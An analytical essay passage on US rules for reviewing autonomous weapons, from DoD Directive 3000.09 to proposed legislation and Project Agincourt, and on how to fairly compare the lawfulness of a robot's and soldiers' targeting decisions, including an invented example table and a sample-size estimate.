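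The US Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, according to the entry *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Breaking Defense reported that no weapon had needed this review as of 2019, and that the department can waive most of it for urgent military need. The directive's 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. Congress has since required the department to report any waiver within 30 days, with its reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA.

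The rules may change soon. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in September at the latest, but no public report of a new version had appeared by early October, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

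Congress is considering stricter rules. In June 2026 Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would set requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. A Senate committee has approved text that would write the directive's review process into law and specify testing criteria, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The department's operational test office, which faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, would have to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries".

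The committee's text would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could improve the evidence more than another simulator would, because it would show which situations occur in practice and how often. Testers could then base their test missions on real ones. They would also need a count of uneventful missions, because 20 failures in 100 missions should lead to different decisions than 20 in 100,000.

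The Pentagon is reorganising to field weapons faster. On 30 September 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* expects one office to handle technology development and development testing, and a joint task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. An organisation that both tests and deploys a weapon has an incentive to pass it. Its tests may still be sound, but outsiders would have more reason to trust a test office that doesn't also have to field the weapon.

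### Whether robots could do better than soldiers

Arkin claims only that robots could obey the law better than soldiers do. If soldiers attack the wrong target once in 50 decisions, a robot that does so once in 100 might save many lives. Making this comparison requires both error rates, and neither is currently known.

For evidence about human troops, Arkin relies mainly on a 2006 survey in which the US Army Surgeon General's office questioned 1,320 American soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants, for example by needlessly hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought troops should treat all of them as insurgents. Just over half of the soldiers and 40 per cent of the marines said they would report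 a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

These figures are alarming, and they give Arkin good grounds for doubting that soldiers reliably respect the law. But they record troops' attitudes and the mistreatment they admitted to, not how often they wrongly opened fire. The 10 per cent includes marines who kicked a prisoner, which an armed aircraft could never do, while a marine who shot a farmer he sincerely believed was holding a rifle might have reported no mistreatment. Calculating a rate would require the number of unlawful attacks and the number of occasions on which troops decided whether to attack, and the survey counted neither.

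It also surveyed ground troops, many of whom had been under fire. The prototype flew an aircraft, so a more relevant human baseline would be a drone crew with time to watch the target and consult a lawyer.

A fair comparison would give people and the program the same scenes, the same sensor images and the same rules of engagement, in random order. Lawyers who did not know which decisions came from people would then judge them. The researchers should record at least:

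- attacks on people or objects that the law protects;
- lawful targets that the person or program declined to attack;
- the number of civilians killed or injured;
- harm to friendly troops who depended on the decision.

Unlawful decisions and civilian deaths need separate counts, because a commander who makes a reasonable mistake with the information he has may kill civilians without breaking the law.

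Restraint complicates the comparison between people and robots. In the invented example below, people and a robot each see 1,000 scenes, half with a lawful target and half with only protected people.

| | People | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on lawful targets | 450 | 200 |
| Attacks on protected people | 20 | 10 |
| Wrongful attacks per 1,000 scenes | 20 | 10 |
| Share of all attacks that are wrongful | 4.3% | 4.8% |

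The robot makes half as many wrongful attacks as people do over the same number of scenes, mostly because it attacks less often. Each of its attacks is slightly more likely to be wrongful than a person's. If the army needs to destroy 450 targets, it will have to send the robot out more than twice as often as people, and the robot will make between 22 and 23 wrongful attacks on average, compared with 20 by people. Whether to count wrongful attacks per scene or per target destroyed depends on whether the army would really fly the extra missions.

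Small differences also take many decisions to detect. Suppose people make a wrongful attack in 2 per cent of scenes and a robot in 1 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 independent decisions from the people and as many from the robot. They would have to recruit many pilots, because one pilot judging all 2,300 scenes would tend to repeat his mistakes.

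Simulations probably understate the advantage a robot gains from feeling no fear or anger. A pilot in a simulator knows that nobody will shoot back and that no friend of his has died, so he may behave much better there than in combat. Combat records are also a poor measure of human error, because armies investigate few attacks and, as the survey suggests, comrades often keep quiet.

The researchers should add a third group, in which people decide after seeing the governor's warnings. Soldiers who are warned that a hospital is within range of the blast might do better than either unaided soldiers or the robot alone. In that case, proof that the robot beats an unaided soldier would be a reason to give soldiers the warnings, but it would not show that the robot should fire by itself.
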